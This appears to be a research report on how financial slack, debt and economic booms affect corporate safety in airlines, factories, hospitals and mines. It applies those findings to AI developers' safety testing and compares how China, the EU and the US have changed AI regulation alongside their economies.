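Workplace injuries are much more common than air crashes, so they allow a more precise test. Cohn and Wardlaw matched American injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 companies. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers.

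When a company's debts rose by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were related to past debt but not to future debt, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, the amount of cash made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the idea that slack improves safety, since cash is the most obvious form of slack.

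For better evidence of cause and effect, they looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt due had to find the money to repay it.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which enriched oil companies that also owned workplaces outside the oil business.

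For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. They then estimated the effect of a large change in a company's yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of its assets.

| Event | Measured change in injuries | Estimate for the large change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Debt due in the credit crisis | +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price | −2.2% | −8.4% |

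The 11.9% looks too high, because the measured change that Cohn and Wardlaw report works out to only 9% or 10%. The oil result depends on just 19 companies, and injuries at the companies with debt due were already following a different trend before the crisis. But the three events affected largely different companies, so it is unlikely that some hidden cause produced the expected result each time. The tax holiday and the oil price also had stronger effects at companies with more debt. Extra money therefore seems to improve safety most at companies that have little to spare.

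The money also has to reach the people who need it. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, which managers had made under pressure to cut costs. BP was making billions of dollars in profit at the time, but the refinery's budget was tight. A safety team inside a rich technology company could face the same problem.

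Lenders can apply similar pressure. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, such as a limit on its debts, its lenders gain more say over how it operates. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), workers then suffer more injuries and illnesses, probably because of pressure to cut costs.

Official inspections may not detect these savings. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer recorded safety violations. Its sample was small, but Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that companies short of money may save in ways that injure workers without breaking the rules inspectors check. Booms also bring dangers. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that higher metal prices raised injury rates in American mines, even though extra cash alone lowered them.

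### Hospitals after the bank stress tests

*Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a hospital's credit suddenly gets tighter. It uses the stress tests that the Federal Reserve introduced after the financial crisis to check whether large American banks could survive another one. Banks often reduced their risky lending after these tests, and hospitals are risky borrowers. The Federal Reserve chose which banks to test by size, so its choice had nothing to do with hospital patients' health.

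Between 2010 and 2016, hospitals that borrowed from the tested banks got smaller, shorter and more expensive loans, according to a 2022 draft by Aghamolla and colleagues. The hospitals responded by admitting more patients, about 367 a year for the average affected hospital, without using more doctors for each type of case. Failures to give proper care, such as treating heart attacks too slowly, rose by 14% to 22% on five of six measures. Patients were more likely to return within 30 days, and an estimated 859 more people a year died of pneumonia across the affected hospitals.

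The same hospitals increased their revenue from patients by 5.7% and became more profitable. Using profits to measure slack would therefore have shown it rising as their care got worse. An AI company that lost access to cheap loans might likewise release more products without hiring more people to test them.

Among hospitals facing the same kind of shock, the damage was greater at those that had held less cash before the stress tests. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that slack protects safety. But the hospitals with more cash may also have had better managers, and the stress tests can't separate the effect of cash from that of management.

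### What managers do with spare resources

Richard Cyert and James March explained how slack can act as a buffer in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In good years, companies give staff, departments and shareholders somewhat more than is needed to keep them, so in bad years they can take some of it back before cutting anything essential. Slack also spares managers from choosing between conflicting goals. For example, if an AI company has 100 units of computing power, its product team wants 80 and its safety team wants 20, both can have what they want. If the supply falls to 85, at least one team must get less, and the product team can usually point to the revenue it brings in.

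Too much slack may be as bad as too little. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found the most innovation at moderate levels of slack. Departments with some slack can try ideas that might fail, but those with a great deal become less disciplined about which projects they continue.

Safety research might follow the same curve, since it also costs money now and may bring benefits late or never. But a curve from two companies may not apply to others. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* examined American companies' profits and sales growth and found that most turning points lay outside the range of slack that real companies have. Within that range, more slack consistently improved or worsened performance, depending on the kind of slack.

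Michael Jensen, a finance economist, was more sceptical of spare cash. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he defined free cash flow as the money a company has left after funding every project that is worth its cost. Managers often spend this money on expansion instead of returning it to shareholders, because running a bigger company brings them more power and pay. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and oil companies kept exploring even when, by Jensen's figures, each dollar spent produced at most 90 cents of value. They also bought businesses they knew little about, including a retailer and an office-equipment maker. Jensen thought debt could help because a company that must pay interest has less money to waste.

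To shareholders, "waste" includes any spending that earns the company less than it costs. Research on preventing a global catastrophe would often count as waste, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Managers with free cash could therefore pay for safety work that investors would refuse to fund, but they could also build a larger model to impress their rivals.

Jensen expected debt to help less at fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and no free cash. These companies must keep raising money from investors, who can judge their plans each time. AI developers that depend on outside funding seem more like these companies than like the oil companies. Their managers have less spare money to waste or to spend on protecting the public.

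### Retreat or gamble

Researchers have made opposite predictions about companies in danger. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that organisations under threat consider less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they know best, a pattern it calls threat rigidity. The paper reviews earlier research, including experiments on how individuals behave under stress, and presents no new data on companies.

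Rigid companies stop trying new things and fall back on their habits. This often makes them look cautious, but it is safe only if the habits are safe. A steelmaker might respond to danger by postponing a new plant. An AI company that grew by releasing a better model every few months might respond by hurrying the next one. If its chief executive made that decision with two or three colleagues, they might never hear the safety team's objections.

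The theory is also vague about what counts as a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting jobs, describe a threat as any event that people expect to harm their vital interests. That definition could cover almost anything from a recession to a rival's new product. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of research and concluded that scholars still need to clarify which threats make organisations rigid.

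The case for expecting wild risks relies on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose their investment but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a company owes 30 and can take a gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 40 and a 75% chance of losing 20, for an average loss of 5.

| Company's cash | Left for owners if it plays safe | Left for owners on average if it gambles | Lenders' average loss from the gamble |
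|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 35 | 5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 60 | 30 | 25 | 0 |

A company with 20 in cash can't pay its debts, so its owners have nothing to lose by gambling. The company with 35 could pay in full, but its owners still do better by gambling because the lenders bear most of the loss. Only the company with 60 has enough in reserve that its owners turn the gamble down. This would explain why Dionne and colleagues found that moral hazard was strongest at struggling airlines.

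March later developed a theory with Zur Shapira about when managers take risks. In it, managers focus either on a target they want to reach or on the point at which the company would run out of resources. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomised experiments on this idea. In one, people who focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it.

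A company that misses its target but has large reserves may take more risks, because it can survive a failure. As its reserves shrink, its managers worry more about survival and become more careful or more rigid. Gambling becomes attractive again once the owners have almost nothing left to lose, unless lenders take control first. Owners and managers may disagree about whether to gamble, since an investor with stakes in 50 companies loses little if one fails, while that company's managers would lose their jobs. An AI developer can always gamble on a larger training run, so a desperate one is probably more likely to gamble than a desperate steelmaker.

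### From airlines to AI developers

Airlines have strong selfish reasons to avoid crashes. Rose notes that an unsafe airline may have to pay more for insurance and staff and charge passengers less. Factory owners also pay about $99,000 per injury, by Cohn and Wardlaw's rough estimate. Many safety measures in these industries eventually pay for themselves, and a company that skips them may be doing so only because it is short of cash.

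Safety measures against an AI catastrophe are different, as two made-up examples show.

| Safety measure | Cost to the company | Later benefit to the company | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a dangerous machine | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Testing an AI system for a rare catastrophic failure | 5 | 1 | 500 |

A company with no spare cash neither replaces the machine nor runs the test. A company with plenty of cash that cares only about profit replaces the machine but skips the test. It would pay for the test only if its managers cared about the public or the law required it. The airline and factory studies are therefore better evidence about ordinary AI failures than about catastrophes.

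Hospitals are a better comparison because patients suffer most of the harm from poor care. Aghamolla and colleagues assume that hospitals care about patients' health as well as profits, and interpret their results as a shift towards profits when money got tight. An AI company that sincerely wanted to protect the public might make the same shift, but more slack could let it keep acting on that concern for longer.

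A richer company also has more reason to be careful, because it has more to lose in court. If an accident causes 10,000 in damage, a company worth 60 can pay at most 60, and a company worth 1,000 can pay at most 1,000. Even the richer company therefore risks only a tenth of the damage it could cause.

Airlines also have to satisfy inspectors. Khadivar and colleagues compared airlines in 70 countries and found that, after controlling for finances, airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter laws and stronger enforcement. If close inspection helps explain why profits made no clear difference at the largest American airlines, slack should matter more for AI developers, whom few governments inspect as closely. But AI developers also have weaker selfish reasons to spend their slack on safety, so the link between slack and safety could be stronger or weaker than it is for airlines.

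All these studies measure a company's own safety, and none tests whether rivals with more slack are more likely to agree on limits. They also don't show that an industry gets safer as it gets richer. Rose excluded anything that affected all airlines in the same year, and Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies that gained or lost cash with similar ones that didn't. If injuries fell by 1% at companies that gained cash but rose by 1% at rivals that cut back on safety to keep up, the comparison would show a benefit of about 2%, although the industry as a whole would be no safer. This effect could be large in an AI race, where rivals watch each other closely.

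The studies are more useful for judging whether a company would keep a safety agreement after signing it. A company that signed while it had plenty of money and later ran short might cut the safety work that auditors don't check. Its rivals could reduce this risk by requiring every member to pay in advance for several years of outside testing.

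## Risk taking in booms

A boom usually gives a company more cash and makes its products more valuable, whereas a tax refund only gives it more cash. In a boom, the company has more money for safety, but it also loses more income whenever it stops work to be careful, because its products are worth more. Metal mines provide the best evidence on how these two changes affect safety, because world markets set the price of metal and injuries are easy to count.

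### Metal prices and mine injuries

Charles and colleagues combined quarterly prices for 16 metals with injury and inspection records from American mines between 1983 and 2015. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's supply of almost all these metals, so no single mine can move the price. The price of a mine's metal may double because of a war or a financial panic abroad, regardless of how the mine treats its workers. The researchers tracked changes within each mine from year to year, so lasting differences in geology or management can't explain the results.

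When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, on average:

- its workers' total hours rose by 0.33%;
- injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%;
- routine inspections found 0.13% more safety violations;
- violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence rose by 0.05%.

At that rate, a 50% price rise would increase injuries per worker by about 6%. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased, so the rise probably didn't come only from workers reporting more injuries when their jobs were secure. Injuries rose among experienced workers too, so the rise wasn't only due to mines hiring more inexperienced people when prices were high.

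Charles and colleagues explain the result by noting that safety takes both money and time. Suppose a repair needs $5,000 of parts and stops production for two hours at a mine that produces $10,000 of metal an hour. The repair costs $25,000, including lost production. If the metal price doubles, the total rises to $45,000 because the lost production is worth twice as much. The mine can afford the repair more easily than before but has more reason to put it off. Members of a cartel face a similar temptation to cheat when demand peaks.

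Safety takes time, which can be expensive. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied what coal mines did after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower, depending on the type of accident, but productivity was also 11% lower. They estimated that the lost output was worth two and a half times as much as the extra safety.

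Charles and colleagues separated the effect of cash from the effect of more valuable output by studying companies that mined several metals. If the price of silver rises, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but an hour of work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. When the prices of the metals from a company's other mines rose by 1%, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't mine made no difference.

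The mining evidence supports the idea that larger rewards encourage risk-taking, but it doesn't show that good times make people underestimate the risk. When prices rose, a mine manager who fully understood the danger could still have decided that stopping work was too expensive, so "careless" may be the wrong word for how managers behaved.

### How prosperity changes borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky developed the best-known theory of how good times lead to financial crises. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. A "hedge" borrower can pay the interest and the principal due. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but must take out new loans to repay the old ones. A "Ponzi" borrower can't pay the interest, so it must sell assets or borrow more.

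In the next table, three companies each owe 10 in interest and 20 in loan repayments this year.

| Borrower | Income | Left over | Left over if interest rises to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Speculative | 15 | −15 | −21 |
| Ponzi | 6 | −24 | −30 |

The higher interest rate turns the speculative company into a Ponzi one, because its income of 15 no longer covers its interest of 16. If lenders lose confidence, both it and the original Ponzi company must sell their assets. When many companies sell at once, the value of those assets collapses.

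Minsky argued that a long period of prosperity moves an economy from mostly hedge borrowers towards speculative and Ponzi ones. Lenders base how much they lend on expected profits, and they make money by finding new ways to lend. After years in which nearly everyone has repaid, a loan that once looked reckless can seem normal. This shift requires some people to expect the good years to continue, but they need not be foolish to expect that.

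Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, tested part of this theory using data from 14 developed countries between 1870 and 2008. In an average year, a country had just under a 4% chance of a financial crisis. If inflation-adjusted bank lending had grown about seven percentage points a year faster than usual over the previous five years, the chance rose by 2.8 percentage points. A country that stayed at this higher risk for five years would have about a 30% chance of a crisis, compared with about 18% at the normal risk.

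Rapid growth in lending is therefore a warning sign, but most lending booms don't lead straight to a crisis. Given one year that brought a crisis and one that didn't, Schularick and Taylor's model would rate the crisis year as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to about 65% when the model was used to predict crises after 1983 from only earlier data. Bordo (2017) objects that many financial crises did not follow a credit-driven boom in asset prices. Bordo thinks only the crises of 1929 and 2007 clearly combined such a boom with a serious recession, and has doubts even about 1929.

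Lending can also grow quickly because borrowers have better projects, so fast growth alone doesn't show that loans became riskier. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an IMF study of financial booms, reports that they did in Ireland. In 2004, more than half of new Irish mortgages were for at least 90% of the home's value. By 2006 the share was almost two-thirds, and almost a third of new mortgages covered the whole price. A 10% fall in house prices wipes out a 10% deposit, and by early 2013 Irish prices had fallen by half after adjusting for inflation.

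The Irish figures don't show whether lenders misjudged the danger or ignored it. In Spain, some lenders seem to have known they were taking too much risk. Dagher cites evidence that Spanish savings banks got round limits on mortgage size by encouraging valuers to overstate house prices by around 30%. If the limit is 80% of a home's value, valuing a €200,000 home at €260,000 allows a loan of €208,000, which is more than the home is worth. As in the mines, people were breaking safety rules because doing so had become profitable.

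### Loosening the rules

Governments often relax financial rules in booms and tighten them after crashes. Dagher examined ten famous booms that ended badly, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing boom of the 2000s. In nearly every case, governments weakened the rules or their enforcement before the crash and overhauled them afterwards. The clearest exception was Sweden, which removed restrictions on its banks before a crisis in the early 1990s but kept supervising them properly.

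Britain's Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, when shares in the South Sea Company had risen from £120 to about £550 in under six months. The Act banned forming new shareholder-owned companies without Parliament's approval. The South Sea Company had pushed for the law because new companies were competing for investors' money. The company's shares then collapsed, and an angry Parliament kept the law for the next century.

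The next great boom began in 1822. British investors bought bonds from newly independent Latin American states and shares in mining companies there. One man, Gregor MacGregor, raised £600,000 for a country he had made up. In February 1825, King George IV said that the nation's great interests had never all thrived so much at the same time. Some legislators wanted to enforce the Bubble Act more strictly, but many members of Parliament had invested in the new companies or sat on their boards. Instead, Parliament repealed the Act that June. Panic broke out in the last three months of the year, and nearly a tenth of English banks had failed by the end of 1826.

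The boom was already three years old when Parliament repealed the Act, so the repeal didn't start it, and historians disagree about whether the Act still restrained anyone by then. After the crash, Parliament added restrictions but also, in 1826, allowed larger banks to open outside London, hoping they would be more likely to survive a panic. The episode is more useful as an example of how a boom can give lawmakers a personal stake in weakening the rules. A legislator with shares in AI companies would have the same conflict of interest.

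The United States has gone through the cycle more than once since the 1990s. In 1999, during the boom in internet shares, Congress repealed the law that had separated ordinary banking from investment banking since the Depression. In 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) from the main rules governing them. After the 2008 crisis it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of financial rules since the 1930s.

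In January 2018 Dagher predicted another round of loosening, and Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks later that year. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) describes how the Federal Reserve then put more emphasis on "reducing burden on firms" while Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was growing rapidly. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the 2018 reform, but American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* disputes this and points to inflation and rising interest rates.

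Regulators are now loosening the rules again. In March 2026 they proposed new rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and dropped a 2023 plan, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Koyluoglu (2026), in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, expects the change to reduce the capital banks need. In September the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to start averaging stress test results over two years and inviting public comment on the scenarios each year, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

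Loosening the rules is not always a mistake, since governments may have made them too strict after the last crash. Dagher takes no position on how strict the rules should be. Dagher chose only booms that ended in a crash, so the ten cases can't show how often governments relax rules in a boom without causing harm.

Politicians may have reasons to loosen rules even if they own no shares. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which voters can't easily tell competent politicians from incompetent ones, so competent politicians take risks with regulation to stand out. In the model, the rules end up too loose in booms. If AI policy works the same way, rules that governments adopt after a frightening accident may not survive the next boom.

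### Rich but unable to stop

Defenders of slack can reply that many booms don't create slack, because borrowing and fixed payments use up the gains, as at the imaginary Lab B. AI companies that sign long contracts for computing power could end up in the same position.

This reply fits the evidence from finance well. Schularick and Taylor found that growth in lending helped predict crises and that other economic measures added very little. Minsky's speculative and Ponzi borrowers also have little slack by definition, since they survive only while somebody keeps lending to them. Their dependence on new loans would help explain why booms are hard to end gently. *Leaning Against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (Schularick, ter Steege and Ward, 2020) found that central banks that raised interest rates to restrain a boom were more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one.

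The reply is weaker for mines. If debts and other commitments were the main reason for danger in a boom, injuries should rise most at mines that are short of cash. Charles and colleagues had no direct measure of this, but a mine whose owner has other mines can usually get help from them when money is tight. A 1% rise in a mine's own metal price increased injuries by 0.164% at these mines, compared with 0.074% at mines whose owner had no others. Injuries rose more at the better-supported mines, probably because they needed the extra cash less and so it improved their safety less.

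The difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and large mining companies may differ from small ones in other ways. But the timing of injuries is also evidence against the reply. Injuries rose in the quarter after a price increase, while prices from more than a year earlier had no clear effect, and a company usually takes longer than three months to borrow heavily and commit to a bigger business. More valuable output seems to be enough to make a mine less safe, even if its owner has plenty of money.

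### Adding up cash and speed

Spare cash should make AI companies more careful, and a larger reward for speed should make them less careful, as the calculations with Gan's race model also suggested. A boom usually brings both, so it could make the companies either safer or more dangerous.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to spend a month testing a new model. The test costs 4 in staff and computing power, and the company also loses the income that the model would have earned that month. The company values the test at 20, because it might prevent an expensive failure. If the company is short of cash, each unit it spends hurts as much as two units would otherwise, because it has to borrow at a high rate or cut something important. It runs the test only if

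20 > m × (4 + r),

where r is the month's lost income and m is 2 for a company short of cash and 1 for a company with cash to spare.

| Situation | m | r | Cost of the test | Does the company run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom, short of cash | 2 | 8 | 24 | No |
| Before the boom, cash to spare | 1 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| Boom brings cash but little extra reward for speed | 1 | 10 | 14 | Yes |
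| Boom brings cash and a large reward for speed | 1 | 20 | 24 | No |
| Boom brings a large reward but commitments absorb the cash | 2 | 20 | 48 | No |

The poorer company starts testing when a boom mainly brings cash, but the richer company stops testing when the boom also brings a large reward for speed. The worst case is a boom in which the company borrows and commits so much that it stays short of cash, because skipping the test is then both more profitable and harder to avoid.

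In the mines, the reward for speed affected injuries much more than extra cash did. By the estimates of Charles and colleagues, a 5% rise in the price of a mine's own metal would increase injuries by about 0.6%. The prices of the company's other metals would have to rise by roughly 30% to bring in enough cash to offset that increase. The ratio could be very different for AI companies, but the reward for speed may well matter even more to them, because working faster could give them a lasting lead, which a gold mine can't get by digging faster than its neighbour.

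Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might adjust how severely they enforce rules to the demand for a company's product. A mine that expects a $30,000 fine for skipping a $25,000 repair will make the repair. If the metal price doubles and the repair costs $45,000, the same fine is no longer enough. A fine that rose with revenue would be more likely to stay above the cost of the repair. For AI, a government could also require every developer to spend the same minimum time on testing, which would reduce the reward for skipping tests without taking away the money that pays for them.

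## How governments' AI rules have moved with their economies

Dagher's study of ten financial booms suggests that governments loosen rules while an economy is growing fast. China instead tightened regulation of its technology companies in 2021, when its economy grew by 8.4%. Regulators had already blocked the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute. They then fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. By mid-2023, after a very weak year for the economy, the government was softening its plans for AI rules.

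China looks like good evidence that governments regulate AI more strictly when they have more to spare. The European Union and the United States fit that pattern less well.

### China's cycle of control and growth

In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China specialists Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel confident about the economy and about Chinese AI, and put growth first when they feel weak.

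| Period | Economic growth | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Catching up | A national AI plan and very few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level with American AI, or ahead in some areas | Fines and investigations, then rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softened rules on generative AI, and a general AI law postponed |
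| From early 2025 | Officially about 5%, with investors wary | Level again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Labels on AI-generated content and closer control of researchers |

Singer and Sheehan explain the crackdown partly by the strength of China's economy at the time. In 2021, growth was fast and technology share prices were high, so the economy seemed able to absorb the damage. The government also wiped out much of the private tutoring industry that year. By June 2023, youth unemployment had reached 21.3%, property investment was falling, and some local governments couldn't pay salaries.

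The rules on generative AI show the change most clearly. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published proposals for changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The economy can't have changed much in three months, so the lobbying was probably the immediate cause, but a government worried about the economy may have been more willing to listen. The state's economic planning agency was the second signatory of the final rules, after the internet regulator, and began checking whether new regulations would hurt business confidence.

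Yearly growth doesn't explain the timing of China's rules well, though. The economy grew quickly from 2017 to 2019, when there were hardly any AI rules. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3%, and the softer rules came in a year of 5.4% growth. China's position in AI relative to the US fits all four periods better. Slack could still matter, because a government that thinks its companies are level or ahead can slow them down with less risk of falling behind, whatever the growth rate.

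Other explanations fit the same dates. By 2020 hundreds of millions of people were getting news and videos from recommendation algorithms, so officials had more to regulate than in 2017. The Communist Party was preparing for its hundredth anniversary in 2021, and Xi Jinping was campaigning against inequality in the technology industry. The weak economy, ChatGPT, American limits on chip exports and protests against Covid lockdowns all came in late 2022, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the easing.

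The crackdown also did little for the kind of safety this report covers. The new rules mostly protected the party's control of information, and one required platforms to promote "positive energy". China became more active in international talks on AI safety during the period of economic weakness that followed. It proposed principles for governing AI in October 2023, attended Britain's AI safety summit that November and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024, although those talks stalled. China had also fallen behind in AI, which gave it a reason to be interested in limits on the leader.

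The last period is the hardest to interpret, because Singer and Sheehan expected confidence in Chinese AI to encourage tighter control and the weak economy to discourage it. The evidence since then suggests that China has leaned towards control. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes Chinese companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic under heavier rules than their foreign competitors face. In 2026 Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. But this shows only that China kept its rules. China has also been short of advanced chips, so its leaders may be less confident than they were in early 2025.

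Loosening the rules may also fail to undo the harm from a crackdown, because investors who expect another one may stay away. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates its technology companies, wrote a 2024 article in TIME titled *Why Big Tech May Never Recover in China*. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025. Singer and Sheehan attribute the drop partly to regulation, along with slow growth and tensions with the United States.

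### Europe delays some duties and keeps others

The European Union adopted the world's most detailed AI law when its economy was barely growing. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after a year in which the EU's economy grew by about 0.5%. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and growth that year was about 1%.

Worries about competitiveness soon became more influential. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States in productivity and technology, partly because of heavy, overlapping regulation. He called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment. A year later he called for a pause in the Act's rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of a package of changes called the digital omnibus.

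According to the law firm Cooley, the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the postponed duties would have started.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit checks and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
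| Two additional bans | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus did not repeal anything already in force, and The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office's main enforcement powers began on schedule on 2 August, as ComplexDiscovery had expected when EU governments approved the changes in June. The Commission can now test general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

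Europe therefore relaxed the rules for ordinary uses of AI and kept the ones most relevant to catastrophes. This may be because the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the rules on the most capable models apply mainly to a few American companies. A government worried about growth can still regulate strictly if the costs fall mainly on foreign companies.

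Slow growth alone can't explain why Europe changed direction, because the economy was growing slightly faster in 2025, at about 1.5%, than when the EU adopted the Act. Draghi had warned that Europe was falling behind, and this had become harder to ignore. The 2024 elections also moved the European Parliament to the right, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year delay. The Trump administration was criticising European technology rules as unfair to American companies. The Commission's explanation was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, which would have been a reason to delay the rules even in a boom.

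### The American turn of June 2026

The US economy was strong at the start of 2025, having grown by 2.8% the year before. On his first day back in office that January, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested around $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. Loosening AI rules during a boom looks like the pattern Dagher found in finance, though the election explains the timing at least as well as the boom does, because Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke the order.

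The government then changed course while the boom continued. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. PPC Land compares it with the Biden rule Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, although, unlike that rule, the new system is voluntary. The order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement, and the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models.

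Ten days later the government went much further, using Commerce Department export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The lawyers writing for Mondaq had already suspected that "voluntary" would be close to mandatory, because a company that refused to take part would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials.

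Security fears explain this turn better than economic conditions do. Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, and officials in Washington and Brussels quickly became concerned about it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the June order followed growing attention to what the most advanced models could do in cyberattacks. The order's contents fit this account, since it deals mainly with cybersecurity and barely covers other subjects, such as jobs. Investment was booming both when Trump revoked Biden's rules and when he introduced his own, so the boom can't explain the change.

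Concern about staying ahead of China limited how far Trump went. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with each model. Burg and Worcester (2026) report in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* that Trump postponed a draft of the order weeks before he signed the final one. If the leading country is four to eight months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a three-month delay to every release would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of its lead, and a one-month delay between an eighth and a quarter. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a company can keep developing its next model during the review.

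The November 2026 congressional elections may also have mattered, since most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. But the president signed the June order without a public ceremony or livestream, according to PPC Land, and he would probably have publicised it more if he had hoped to win votes with it.

### Six changes and too many causes

The next table puts the changes side by side.

| Change | Growth at the time | Position in AI | Other possible causes |
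|---|---|---|---|
| China tightens, 2020–22 | 2.3%, then 8.4% | Level or ahead, in its leaders' view | Mass use of algorithms, party politics |
| China softens its plans, 2023 | 5.4%, after 3.1% | Behind | Lobbying, protests, chip controls |
| EU adopts the AI Act, 2023–24 | 0.5%, then 1% | Behind | A process that began in 2021 |
| EU delays high-risk rules, 2025–26 | About 1.5% in 2025 | Behind | Lobbying, elections, late standards |
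| US loosens, January 2025 | 2.8% in 2024 | Ahead | A change of president |
| US tightens, June 2026 | Investment boom continues | Ahead | Fear of cyberattacks |

Governments might tighten AI rules when their economies are strong and loosen them when their economies are weak. This pattern fits four of the six changes, if China's economy counts as strong in 2021 and weak after 2022. The exceptions are the EU's adoption of the AI Act and Trump's first decision. This is weak evidence for the pattern, because coin-flip guesses would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time.

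The theory that governments tighten rules when they feel ahead in AI fits the same four cases but not the other two. Strong economies and feeling ahead in AI went together in all six, so the table can't show which mattered.

Three governments are too few to show what caused AI rules to change, because there are at least five serious candidates: economic growth, relative position, elections, lobbying and security fears. The governments also influenced each other, so their decisions are not independent tests. China eased its rules partly because an American company had released ChatGPT, and Europe delayed its high-risk rules while the United States was pressing it to loosen them.

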